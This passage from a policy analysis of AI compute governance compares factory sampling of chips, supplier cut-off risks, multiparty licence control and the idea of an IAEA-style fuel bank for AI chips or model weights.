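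Someone would also have to check the factories. Aarne and Petrie propose taking a random sample of finished devices apart, for example one in a thousand. If a saboteur altered n devices, the chance of catching at least one would be:

1 − 0.999^n

The chance that sampling finds at least one altered device is 0.1% if one device has been altered, 63% if 1,000 have, and over 99% if 5,000 have. Sampling is therefore a good defence against large-scale secret training but a poor one for sealed weights, since a thief may need to break only one device to copy the model.

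### When a supplier breaks its promise

Suppliers have already cut off customers who had broken no conditions, at Tarapur and in June 2026. Hardware licences could make this worse. A state that owns an ordinary chip can use it until it wears out, but if chips needed a new certificate every month, the supplier could withhold the certificates and shut down chips already running in the state's own hospitals.

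One reply is to share the switch. Under Belfield's multiparty control, a large training run could start only after every party had approved it. That makes sense for dangerous training. Applied to a hospital's monthly licence, it would increase the risk of a cut-off, because any one party could refuse. Suppose that five parties each had a 5% chance of refusing in a given year, independently of one another. If all five had to approve, the chance of losing the licence would be:

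1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 23%

If the licence lapsed only after at least three of the five refused, the chance of a lapse would be about 0.1%. Allies tend to refuse together, so the real benefit would be smaller, but requiring more refusals would still make access more secure. Safe training, by contrast, calls for requiring many approvals. Aarne and Petrie discuss both consensus and supermajorities for changing the rules built into chips, as well as a baseline set of rules that would serve as a fallback and a "bill of rights". If that baseline let existing hospital systems keep running, a supplier could not stop them by withholding an update.

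Woodward and Rogoyski rely on law and diplomacy to protect access. Notice periods and remedies would discourage a government from breaking its promise, though one that believed it faced an emergency might still do so. The state that lost access would then have to fall back on locally stored weights. The annotated draft, by contrast, makes access depend on continued membership, so members would have no independent reserve of large-scale computing if the council ruled against them unfairly.

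### Whether any design includes a fuel bank

None of these designs has an equivalent of the IAEA's fuel bank, which combines an existing stock, published conditions for release and a decision-maker independent of the supplier. The fallback purchase rights are closest in purpose, but Woodward and Rogoyski do not specify what a state could buy, from whom or after what event. The annotated draft has the most similar procedure, with a presumption of approval and a 30-day deadline. Its agency might take charge of chips from states that left, but the draft has no rule for lending them to a compliant state that had lost its supply.

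A stockpile of chips would work less well than the fuel bank because AI chips can become outdated within a few years, while uranium in a cylinder keeps its value for decades. An agency could instead reserve computing time in several countries and renew the contracts as the hardware changed. It could also hold encrypted copies of models and release the decryption keys under agreed conditions. Storing the copies would cost little, but once someone decrypted one, the agency could not make it secure again.

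The conditions for release would be harder to write than those for uranium. If a supplier cuts off reactor fuel over a political quarrel, the fuel itself is no more dangerous than before. But the US government restricted Fable 5 in June 2026 because of a reported weakness in its model safeguards, so a bank that automatically supplied the same model would have supplied the same weakness. It could have offered an older model, such as Opus 4.8, which stayed available throughout the shutdown. The hospitals could probably have managed with that, but the cyber agency would have had to face newer attacks with an older model.
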